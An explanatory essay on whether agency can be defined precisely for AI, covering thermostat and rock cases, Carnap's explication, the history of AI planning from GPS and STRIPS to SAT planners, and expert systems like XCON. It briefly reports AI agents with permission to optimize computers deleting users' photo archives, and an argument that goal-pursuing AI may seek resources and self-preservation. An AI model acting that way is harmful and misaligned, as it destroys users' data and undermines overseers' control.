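# Can agency be defined precisely enough to be useful for AI systems?

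## What a definition of agency is supposed to do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Agency is the property that makes a system an agent, usually described as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Researchers mostly accept this but disagree about whether a system needs anything more to qualify. The disagreement matters in practice because people who worry about dangerous AI often explain their concern in terms of agents, goals and plans, and some critics reply that these words have no exact meaning.

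A thermostat, a chess program and a language model that edits code in a loop have all been called agents, but accounts of agency disagree widely about such cases. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point and turns on the heat when the room is too cold. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI count this as agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) takes the common intuition to be the opposite, that a thermostat merely reacts and cannot weigh alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for being an agent, which the thermostat fails because it keeps to its set point without appraising what a reading signifies. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) hold that a thermostat on its own is not an agent, but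 that a thermostat taken together with the process that designed it is.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) readily treat AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, as an artificial agent. Kenton and colleagues, however, hold that a system trained this way is generally not an agent once engineers stop updating it, because it will not adjust if its actions start to have different effects. But AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations while it plays, so it is not obvious whether it counts as an agent under their rule.

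A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. In a coding loop, software gives the model a task and some files, carries out the edits and commands the model writes, returns the results (such as a failed test) as new text, and repeats the process. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, treats language models with tools as an edge case, and thinks that one system can count as an agent while another with a similar architecture does not. Chai and Railton are more willing to call these systems agents, though they note that an engineer supplies the end goal and the system works out only the sub-goals and steps. Kaur reports in *In the AI industry, 'agentic' takes on a life of its own* that the industry uses "agentic" even more freely.

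Hardly anyone wants to call a rock an agent, so a definition of agency that includes rocks probably includes everything. But rocks are harder to exclude than one might expect. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe, which stops the water as well as if someone had designed it to. An argument discussed at the LessWrong post *Decomposing agency* excludes a cubic metre of rock because any vibration that reaches its surface carries on into the middle, so it has no interior in the informational sense. One commenter could not see why that followed, and prefers to ask whether a proposed definition would class a black hole as an agent.

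Agency is distinct from several related concepts. Goal-directedness is the degree to which one can explain or predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that determines what a system does given what it has observed; "heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is a complete policy. A plan, in the formal sense, is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a state that meets a goal condition. The thermostat therefore has a policy but no plan. The coding loop may write out a list of steps (find the failing test, change the function, run the tests again), but that list may not be what actually produces the edits. In ordinary English, "agency" can mean a person's own power to act or, as Kaur observes, the job of acting on somebody else's behalf. A coding loop does act on somebody's behalf, but that doesn't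 establish whether it has agency in the first sense.

### What "definition" can mean

People may want different things from a definition of agency. Philosophers have traditionally asked for necessary and sufficient conditions, a list that every agent satisfies in full and nothing else does. Abel and colleagues work from such a list, taken largely from the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must also be the source of its own actions, which is true of a bird flapping its wings but not of a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. Finally, it must have a goal or norm that regulates what it does, and it must adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

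A critic can defeat a list like this with a single counterexample: a clear agent that fails a condition, or a clear non-agent that meets them all. The method therefore depends on cases that everyone already agrees on. The rock is such a case, but people who disagree about the thermostat will each see it as a counterexample to the other's list. There are also many such lists. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity, and criticizes the standard philosophical theory of action for depending on mental states when AI systems with no obvious mental states behave much like agents. Chai and Railton advise against seeking a canonical definition. They would place each system in a space of seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, each a matter of degree. A motion-sensitive light switch is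 near the bottom of that space, and a sponge larva that swims toward light and dodges threats is somewhat higher. They see a difference in kind between the larva and a grain of sand drifting in the same current.

Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed replacing a vague concept, from everyday language or an earlier stage of inquiry, with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. He called this method explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out his four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to preserve its intended uses, and it should be exact, fruitful, and simple. A fruitful concept is one people can use to state laws or to connect the subject with theories that already work. Simplicity only decides between candidates that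 do equally well on the other three criteria. The similarity requirement allows changes in what the concept covers. In Carnap's own example, the everyday concept of fish once included whales, and zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept served biology better.

Carnap's treatment of "confirmed" is an example of this method. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, but philosophers had found that some plausible assumptions about the word together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two exact concepts. E absolutely confirms H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), exceeds some fixed threshold. E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before considering E. If the threshold is 50%, evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it incrementally but not absolutely.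 The paradox arose because some of the assumptions were about absolute confirmation and others were about incremental confirmation. Assumptions about "agency" may well mix distinct concepts in a similar way.

On this view, no explication is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with a neater one changes the subject. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so nothing is lost by giving up the original wording. The same dispute applies to AI, because someone who fears AI agents and is given a formula can fairly ask whether it describes what they feared. Brun (2015) argues that it is a confusion to call explications definitions, and describes explication as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes. People who demand a definition of agency rarely say whether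 a re-engineered concept would satisfy them.

Kenton and colleagues propose an operational test, a procedure for deciding whether a system is an agent. The experimenter changes what the system's actions bring about and checks whether its policy changes in response. If it does, the system is an agent. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then swaps the two cheese probabilities and lets the mouse learn of the change over repeated trials. Choosing left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70,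 so a mouse that was going right because of the cheese will start going left.

The rock in the pipe fails this test because it doesn't change when somebody widens the pipe. The thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching as before if an engineer converted the heater to cool the room. Designers who knew of the conversion would have built a different thermostat, which is why Kenton and colleagues count the device and its design process together as an agent. The coding loop would probably pass in many cases, since the model can read an unexpected result and try another command. The test is attractive because two people who run it on the same system should get the same answer. But somebody still has to decide where the system ends and which changes to try, and whether the thermostat passes depends on that decision.

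Finally, a writer can stipulate what "agent" will mean. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's broad textbook definition, on which anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors is an agent. It then adopts a narrower meaning for one essay, defining an agent as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and acts in an environment. This includes the coding loop but excludes an ordinary thermostat, purely as a result of how the term is defined. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* chooses a notion based on utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how preferable they are, because its target is quantum theories of mind and free will. Bent stipulates a definition for a whole field, requiring that an agent measurably and persistently alter its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain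 some representation of the environment's state between interactions. A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be useless or mislead readers who keep assuming the word's ordinary meaning.

### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on the concept of agency in AI safety runs as follows:

1. Decades of attempts have produced no agreed, rigorous definition of agency.
2. A term without such a definition has no determinate content.
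3. The safety concerns about AI need the term.
4. So those concerns fail.

The evidence on step 1 is historical. Bent quotes complaints from the 1990s that the field had no accepted definition of "agent", and compares two recent papers from one AI conference that both have "agent" in the title. One is about language models in a hierarchy that makes medical decisions, and the other is about systems that learn games such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations before adding their own. "Agreed" and "rigorous" are separate requirements, however, because a definition can be mathematically exact, as theirs is, without the field adopting it. The evidence therefore has to cover both. The history of "plan" and "goal" is also relevant to this step, because sceptics tend to group those words with "agent".

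Step 2 is a claim about language, and a survey of failed definitions can't establish it alone. The relevant evidence is whether people who use the word agree about cases, and whether using it helps them predict anything. Abel and colleagues cite a result that seems to support the sceptic, from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. Saying that a system has some goal therefore excludes nothing until somebody adds a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. On the other hand, people used words like "fish" and "confirmed" successfully long before anyone made them exact. *Agency is not a natural kind*, another forum post, grants that agency is among the most predictively useful concepts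 people have but denies that it marks a clear boundary in the world. One reply asks whether this argument would prove too much, since agency seems as respectable a kind as various concepts in biology.

To test step 3, one has to try restating the safety arguments without the words "agent" and "goal". In a typical version, Kenton and colleagues argue that systems that competently pursue goals might be dangerous because their behaviour can go wrong in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and because they may seek resources and self-preservation as means to their other goals. Some reports of harm keep their meaning without these words. Kaur mentions AI agents that had permission to optimize the contents of their operators' computers and sometimes deleted photo archives, which can be described without a theory of agency. Forecasts about systems that do not exist yet are harder to restate,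 because there is no behaviour to describe.

Step 4 is an inference, so checking it means asking whether it follows from the earlier steps. For it to follow, "definition" has to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. Showing that agency lacks agreed necessary and sufficient conditions doesn't show that it lacks any workable test. "Fail" also needs a precise meaning, because an argument can lack support even when the danger it describes is real.

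Some people accept the argument and would stop using the word "agency". Others treat agency as an observer's description, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did with his intentional stance. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, treats it as something that people attribute to one another and to machines. Others hope to measure it, and *Agents and Devices* (2018) offers a way to do so by comparing how well a goal-seeking description and a mechanical one fit the same behaviour. Many engineers and lawmakers would rather stipulate a meaning that suits a particular benchmark or statute. Some would do without a definition and state the safety concerns in terms of what a system does and under what conditions.

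## How AI research defined planning

AI researchers have written planning programs since the late 1950s and settled on a definition of planning that fits in a paragraph, although sceptics often say that decades of work have produced no rigorous definition of either "plan" or "agent". This definition covers much less than people usually mean by planning, and by the late 1980s some researchers in the field argued that it had little to do with how people or animals act.

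### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the General Problem Solver (GPS) at a Paris conference in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month. A problem for GPS consists of objects and of operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in logic the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. GPS compares the object it has with the one it must produce, finds a difference, and looks for an operator that affects differences of that kind. If the operator doesn't apply yet, GPS first tries to solve the sub-problem of making it applicable.

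Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis. Their everyday example is a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The difference between where the son is and where he needs to be is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can phone the shop and ask it to bring one. In one of their logic examples, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It moves R to the end, rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and then swaps P and Q.

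GPS also had a technique that its designers called planning, though the word later came to mean something else. The program dropped some details of the problem, such as the order of the symbols, solved the simplified version, and used that solution as a guide to the original. A plan in 1959 was therefore a rough solution that might be impossible to carry out. In the designers' example, GPS generated several plans. One failed when the program tried it on the full formulas, and the next one worked.

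GPS already had the concept of what the field later called a plan, a sequence of operators leading from the given object to the desired one, but called it a solution. The concept therefore stayed the same while its name changed, although a sceptic could cite the change as evidence that the word "plan" has no fixed meaning. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that stating any problem requires a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. The formal definition of a planning problem supplies both.

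### STRIPS

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot, Shakey, was about the size of a small refrigerator and pushed boxes around a few rooms. The planner represents a state of the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". It represents each thing the robot can do as an operator with a precondition, a delete list of statements that may stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. Their operator for pushing object k from place m to place n looks like this:

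- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

In the simplest version of the formalism, a state s is the set of facts that are true, and every other fact is false. An operator o has preconditions pre(o), an add list add(o) and a delete list del(o), each of which is a set of facts. It is applicable in s if pre(o) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains every precondition. Applying it removes the facts in del(o) and then adds those in add(o), which produces the state (s − del(o)) ∪ add(o). A planning problem consists of a finite set of facts, a set of operators, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A plan is a finite sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact, with each operator applicable in the state where it is applied.

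The add and delete lists were a response to the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green described actions entirely in logic, so Green also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, the program needed an axiom that boxes normally stay put when the robot moves, and after each move it had to prove that box B was still where it had been. With 20 actions and 100 facts, a designer could need nearly 2,000 such axioms if each action changes only a few facts. In *STRIPS*, an earlier note on the system that used add and delete lists, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed to name only the facts that an operator changes and assume that the rest stay the same.

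In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this representation of operators arguably their main technical contribution. They also noted that it assumes only one action can happen at a time, actions take effectively no time, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. These assumptions are false in most real environments, but they do not make the definition less exact.

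The approach had become standard by 1990. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990) put GPS, Green's system and STRIPS together in a chapter on the field's beginnings. *Current AI* (Luger, 2025) still describes planning in much the same way, as a search through descriptions of the world for one that meets the goal.

### The Sussman anomaly

The Sussman anomaly, a problem with three blocks, shows the difference between defining a plan and finding one. It is named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on a block-stacking program at MIT in the early 1970s. At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block or the block where it is going.

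Many early planners handled a two-part goal by achieving one part and then turning to the other. Suppose block C is on block A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it must take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move because both blocks are clear, but the result is a tower with B at the top, C in the middle and A at the bottom. To get A out, it must take B off C. Whichever part the planner achieves first, it has to undo that part to achieve the other.

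The solution is to interleave the two jobs:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B from the table onto C.
3. Move A from the table onto B.

No shorter plan exists, because A and B both have to move and A can't move until C does.

The anomaly is a defect in a method of search, and the definition of a plan still applies. The three moves are a plan, while "C to the table, A onto B" is not, because B isn't on C at the end. A planner that puts A onto B too early and then undoes the move also ends up with a plan: C to the table, A onto B, A back to the table, B onto C, A onto B. This plan has five moves, two of them unnecessary.

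### What the formal work found

The 1971 version of STRIPS allowed a state to contain any logical statement, including compound ones, but its definitions didn't make clear what should happen to the compound ones when an action changed the facts. Suppose a state contains "the robot is at a" and also "the robot is at a or the door is open", which is true because of where the robot is. The robot leaves a, and the planner deletes "the robot is at a". If the compound statement stays, a theorem prover that knows the robot is elsewhere will conclude that the door is open.

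Nilsson and Fikes's 1970 note proposed a cautious rule that the planner also delete any statement mentioning a deleted fact. Read literally, the rule would also delete general laws, such as "an object in one place is not in another", the first time the robot pushed a box. Fikes and Nilsson conceded in 1993 that their treatment of the frame problem was "vague and flawed", and credited Vladimir Lifschitz with a satisfactory repair. *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, a 1985 note, had set out to express STRIPS in the kind of logic Green used.

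Lifschitz (1987) stated conditions under which an operator's description is sound. In every state where the precondition holds, it must be possible to perform the action, and everything on the add list must be true afterwards. Every simple fact that was true before must still be true unless it is on the delete list. Lifschitz allowed compound statements in the add list and the initial description only if they are true in every possible state. He proved that if all these conditions are met and the initial description is true, the robot can carry out any sequence of operators that the planner accepts, and the planner's description of the result will be true.

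The door example violates these conditions, because "the robot is at a or the door is open" is compound and is not true in every state. In *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020) formalised Lifschitz's theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every inference in a proof. The file *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains the soundness theorem and its proof. The sceptic is right that the field worked with a flawed definition for 16 years, but Lifschitz could find the flaw only because Fikes and Nilsson had stated their definition precisely enough for it to be shown wrong.

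David Chapman's planner TWEAK, which he also described in 1987, dealt with the Sussman anomaly by not fixing the order of steps too early. A block can't be moved while another block is on top of it, so this kind of planner would work out that B has to move onto C before A moves onto B, and that C has to move to the table before B moves onto C. The only order left is to move C, then B, then A.

TWEAK was based on what Chapman called a truth criterion, a rule for deciding whether a fact is certain to hold at a given point in a plan whose steps are only partly ordered. The initial state or an earlier step must make the fact true. If any other step might come before that point and make the fact false, a step between it and that point must make the fact true again. Chapman called the destructive steps "clobberers" and the restoring ones "white knights".

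Chapman then proved that planning in TWEAK's language is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every problem in the language, whether a plan exists. He showed how to translate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, into a planning problem that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine for every machine whether it halts. Chapman's result depends on unlimited memory, which in planning terms means infinitely many possible facts. With only n possible facts, there are at most 2^n states, and a program could in principle search them all.

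He also showed that checking a plan can be hard if an operator's effects depend on the situation, as when pushing a tray also moves whatever is on it. Deciding whether a fact is certain to hold at some point in a partly ordered plan is then NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems avoids a very steep increase in running time on the worst cases, and most researchers believe that none exists.

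Tom Bylander (1994) proved that, in the finite case, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, since one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it.

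The difficulty arises because a problem with a short description may have only very long plans. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and more than 18 quintillion for 64, although a description of the 64-disc puzzle fits on a few pages.

Deciding whether a plan exists needs surprisingly little memory, however. To find out whether a target state is reachable within 1,024 moves, a program can try each possible state as a halfway point, checking whether that state is reachable within 512 moves and whether the target is reachable from it within another 512. It does each of those checks by halving again, and reuses the same memory for each attempt. With n facts it needs at most about n levels of halving, and each level stores a few states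 of n bits, so the memory grows roughly as n², though the time can be astronomical.

Some restricted kinds of planning are much easier. If no operator has a delete list and preconditions only require facts to be true, a program can decide quickly whether a plan exists, because making one fact true never makes another false. This result helped researchers build planners.

The undecidability and PSPACE-completeness results are evidence that planning has a precise definition, since nobody could prove such theorems about a vague concept. Critics sometimes present these results as failures of the planning programme. In a practical sense they may be, because they show that no planner will be fast on every problem.

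### How far constraint solvers took over

Constraint solvers have been used to solve planning problems, although another version of the sceptical history holds that planning never worked and constraint solvers replaced it. A constraint solver is a program that finds values for variables that satisfy every stated condition, or shows that no such values exist. In a satisfiability (SAT) solver, the variables can only be true or false. In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating planning problems into this form. In 1996, they reported that better translations and solvers made the method competitive with the best specialised planners on a set of hard problems.

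The translation needs a fixed number of time steps. For each time it has one true-or-false variable per fact, and for each step one variable per action. The three blocks have 12 facts (six ways for one block to be on another, three ways for a block to be on the table, and three for a block to be clear) and 18 possible moves. A two-step version has three times and two steps, so it uses 3 × 12 + 2 × 18 = 72 variables. A three-step version uses 4 × 12 + 3 × 18 = 102. The conditions are that

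- the facts at time 0 match the initial state;
- the goal facts are true at the last time;
- if an action happens, its preconditions are true just before it and its effects hold just after it;
- if a fact changes, some action that changes it happened at that step;
- at most one action happens at each step.

With two steps, no assignment satisfies all of these. "A on B" and "B on C" both start false and must end up true, so one step must move A onto B and the other must move B onto C. A is not clear at time 0, so B must move onto C at step 1 and A onto B at step 2. The second move requires A to be clear at time 1, but only moving C at step 1 could have cleared it. A solver that derives this contradiction has shown that no two-step plan exists.

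With three steps there is exactly one solution, and its action variables give the same three moves as before. The table shows the main facts at each time.

| Fact | Time 0 | Time 1 (C moved to the table) | Time 2 (B moved onto C) | Time 3 (A moved onto B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on A | true | false | false | false |
| A clear | false | true | true | true |
| B clear | true | true | true | false |
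| C clear | true | true | false | false |
| B on C | false | false | true | true |
| A on B | false | false | false | true |

Here the constraint solver does the searching, and the planning formalism supplies everything it works on. The conditions on preconditions and effects are the STRIPS operators written as logic, and the condition on change serves the same purpose as the STRIPS assumption. The answer is a plan in the same sense as before. If no plan of a given length exists, the planner allows one more step and tries again.

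Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995, is partway between a constraint solver and a conventional planner. It builds alternating layers of facts and actions that might be possible at each step, and marks pairs that can't occur together. For the three blocks, "A on B" and "B on C" both appear by the second step, but Graphplan marks them as incompatible, so it adds a third layer without searching for a two-step plan.

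Heuristic-search planners explore states directly, using an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. One common estimate is the number of steps a solution would take if operators had no delete lists, as in the easy case above. At the start of the three-block problem, this estimate is three, which is correct. After the mistaken opening "C to the table, A onto B", the true distance is still three, but the estimate is two because the simplified problem still counts A as being on B after the planner has moved it off.

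The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, gives some evidence about which methods did best. In its STRIPS track that year, IPP, STAN and Kautz and Selman's Blackbox built planning graphs like Graphplan's, and Blackbox then passed its graph to SAT solvers. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's HSP used heuristic search instead. In 2000 Jörg Hoffmann's heuristic planner FF stood out among the fully automatic entries. In 2004 the heuristic planner Fast Downward won the category for good but not necessarily optimal plans, and Kautz and Selman's SATPLAN won the category for optimal plans. In 2006 SATPLAN tied for first in the optimal category with MaxPlan, which also used a SAT solver.

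SATPLAN, however, minimised only the number of time steps, and it could put several compatible actions in one step. In 2008 the organisers began asking for plans with the lowest total cost, and Gamer, which searched large sets of states at once, won the new category. LAMA, another heuristic planner, won the category for good plans in 2008 and 2011.

On these results, constraint solving led one part of planning for a few years and remained a serious method afterwards, but it didn't replace planning. The claim that it did is better supported in product configuration, which belongs to the history of expert systems. The competition is also evidence about whether researchers agreed on this rigorous definition. Groups with very different methods submitted planners that read the same problem files, and they accepted a checking program's result as settling whether an output was a plan.

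Plan checkers had bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in existing checkers and built a replacement that they proved correct. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, proved a translation of planning problems into logic correct. They used it to test a leading SAT-based planner and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length. Showing that a checker or planner was wrong required a definition that did not depend on any program.

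### Whether people and animals plan this way

A different criticism is that the formalism, though exact, does not describe human planning. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, made this case in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system held a plan for each copying job and treated users' actions on the machine as steps in that plan, but it could not detect what they said or where they looked. When users misread an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, the system carried on as if they had understood.

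Suchman concluded that people use plans as one resource among others, and that plans do not control what people do the way a program controls a computer. Her best-known example is a canoeist who, before going down a series of rapids, may well decide to keep left and then go between two rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist reacts to the current and relies on skill. In Suchman's view, the plan helps put the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

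The AI researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman reached a similar view. Chapman, who had built TWEAK, published his results on how hard planning could be in the same year that he and Agre published their alternative to planning. Agre had begun by collecting examples of real planning from his own life, filling notebooks with episodes such as cutlery sliding toward the garbage disposal while he washed dishes. He came to think that AI's concepts fitted these episodes badly.

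Their program Pengi (1987) plays a video game in which a penguin in a maze of ice blocks must avoid bees and can kill them by kicking blocks at them. At each moment, a fixed network of logic circuits takes in what is on the screen and selects an action, without ever building a sequence of future moves. While STRIPS tracks every object by name, such as box B, Pengi represents things by their role in what the player is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Different bees can fill that role at different times.

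In *What Are Plans For?*, Agre and Chapman distinguished two views of plans. They understood the planning literature to treat a plan as a program that an agent executes. They preferred to think of a plan as more like a friend's directions to a house, which leave out most of the journey. The walker has to work out on the way what "the second left" refers to.

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that robots could do without a central model of the world. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for distant places, each connected to sensors and motors. He also argued that planning researchers did the hard part themselves when they reduced a cluttered room to three blocks, a table and the relation "on", leaving the planner only a puzzle to solve.

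Later work within planning supports part of Brooks's complaint. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real problem into a STRIPS-like language can yield a model with no solution, or one whose solutions are wrong for the real problem. Some real problems cannot be expressed in such languages. Lifschitz's theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes that the operator descriptions are true of the world, and the designer may get them wrong.

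Defenders of planning had several replies. Fikes and Nilsson could point out that they had never expected Shakey to follow a plan blindly, because the actual result of a step often differed from the predicted one. Their program worked out which facts the rest of the plan still depended on and checked them after each step, starting from the goal and working backwards. If a later part of the plan was already possible, Shakey skipped ahead, and if a step had failed, Shakey could repeat it. If no part of the plan applied, the planner made a new one. This answers the charge that planners ignore surprises, but it doesn't show that people work in the same way.

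Matthew Ginsberg argued in 1989 that purely reactive systems could not scale. A system that stores a response for every situation needs an entry for each combination of sensor readings, and 30 yes-or-no sensors already allow more than a billion combinations. He challenged supporters of reactive systems with a block-stacking problem in which the blocks have to spell "fruitcake". Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* presented a program in Pengi's style that solved it. The program used simulated visual attention to pick out the few blocks that mattered at each moment, so it didn't need an entry for every arrangement. This was a good answer to the challenge as Ginsberg posed it, but it is less clear how well the approach extends to problems where an action that looks good now prevents the system from reaching the goal much later.

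Engineers mostly combined the two approaches, using a planner for longer stretches and reactive routines for moment-to-moment control. Luger counts the control of a NASA deep-space craft among the successes of explicit models. Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak modelled the craft's propulsion system as a graph of possible configurations, so that if a valve stuck or a thruster failed, the controller could find a change that worked around the fault. The formalism suits a propulsion system much better than a kitchen, because engineers designed the valves and know nearly everything that can happen to them.

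In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots did manipulate symbols, since their internal signals stood for things in the world and led to actions, so these systems fit the older account of thought. Agre found this kind of response frustrating. He thought AI researchers used "planning" to mean a specific family of algorithms when they wrote programs, but almost any orderly behaviour when they talked about people. In their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which influenced the field, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order in which an organism carries out a sequence of operations, but they never said what a process was. Under a definition that loose, denying that people plan seems to mean denying that their behaviour has any order.

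The sceptic's claim about definitions is therefore only partly right. Researchers defined the planning problem exactly, repaired the definition when Lifschitz found a flaw in it, and agreed on it well enough to run competitions. They did not produce an agreed account of planning as a mental activity, and applying the formal definition to a person doesn't supply one, because it classifies sequences of actions regardless of what produced them. A toddler who happens to move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B has carried out a plan in the formal sense without having planned anything. A chess player can also spend an hour planning a line that turns out to be illegal, and so have no plan in that sense. Deciding whether a toddler, a penguin-playing program or a language model is planning requires knowing how it arrived at its actions, which the definition of a planning problem doesn't cover.

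## What became of expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case. Companies spent heavily on these programs in the 1980s. Constraint solvers later largely replaced them in product configuration and partly replaced them in scheduling. Probabilistic models took over in medical diagnosis, and classifiers that learn from past transactions took over in credit-card fraud detection. Rules also survive in a good deal of ordinary business software. One sceptical account, that expert systems failed and constraint solvers replaced them, is therefore only partly right.

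### How a rule-based system runs

A rule-based system has a set of rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter (or inference engine) that decides which rule to apply next.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN used a method called backward chaining. To find out whether an organism was a streptococcus, it looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions through other rules or by asking the doctor. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN, even though it scored higher than five Stanford faculty members in a blind test that Victor Yu and colleagues published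 in 1979. Specialists rated its treatments for meningitis acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty members.

XCON, originally called R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose components, so most of its systems were one of a kind. An order might lack a cable or include parts that didn't work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, and Digital had tried and failed to automate the job. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes writing a prototype at Carnegie Mellon University with about three months' work.

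XCON worked forwards from the order. On each cycle, the interpreter found the rules whose conditions matched the facts in working memory, chose one, and applied it. This changed the facts, and so changed which rules matched next. If two rules matched and one used all the other's facts plus some more, the interpreter chose that more specific rule. One of McDermott's example rules applies when XCON is placing circuit boards and has picked a board for connecting terminals. If the board has no panel space yet and a suitable rack has enough free slots, the rule makes XCON check the panel space next.

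A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. XCON hardly ever needed to go back, because the specialists knew enough about which component to place next. It produced a good layout by applying the matching rules until none were left. McDermott had expected it to need to propose partial layouts, test them, and reject the bad ones.

### XCON's record

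Digital tested XCON in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders, with six specialists checking the results. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that the human editors didn't normally work out. Digital began using the program in January 1980, and many people there expected it to get 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December, Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

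McDermott divides the causes of these reports into five groups of similar size. Two of them, bad input and a misunderstanding by the person reporting, were not XCON's fault. The other three were wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules, so XCON was at fault in perhaps 24% of orders. This is about the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50 orders, so people may have been disappointed more because of their expectations than because XCON had got worse.

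The program improved later. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of lecture notes, credits it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98%, and savings of $25 million a year. Notes from the University of Auckland put the savings at about $40 million a year and attribute the figure to Digital. The figures may refer to different years, or the larger one may include related programs. If Digital processed the 80,000 orders evenly over seven years, $25 million a year would be about $2,200 an order, which is plausible for machines that could cost well over $100,000. But any estimate of the savings depends on what mistakes would have cost without XCON, so neither figure is very reliable.

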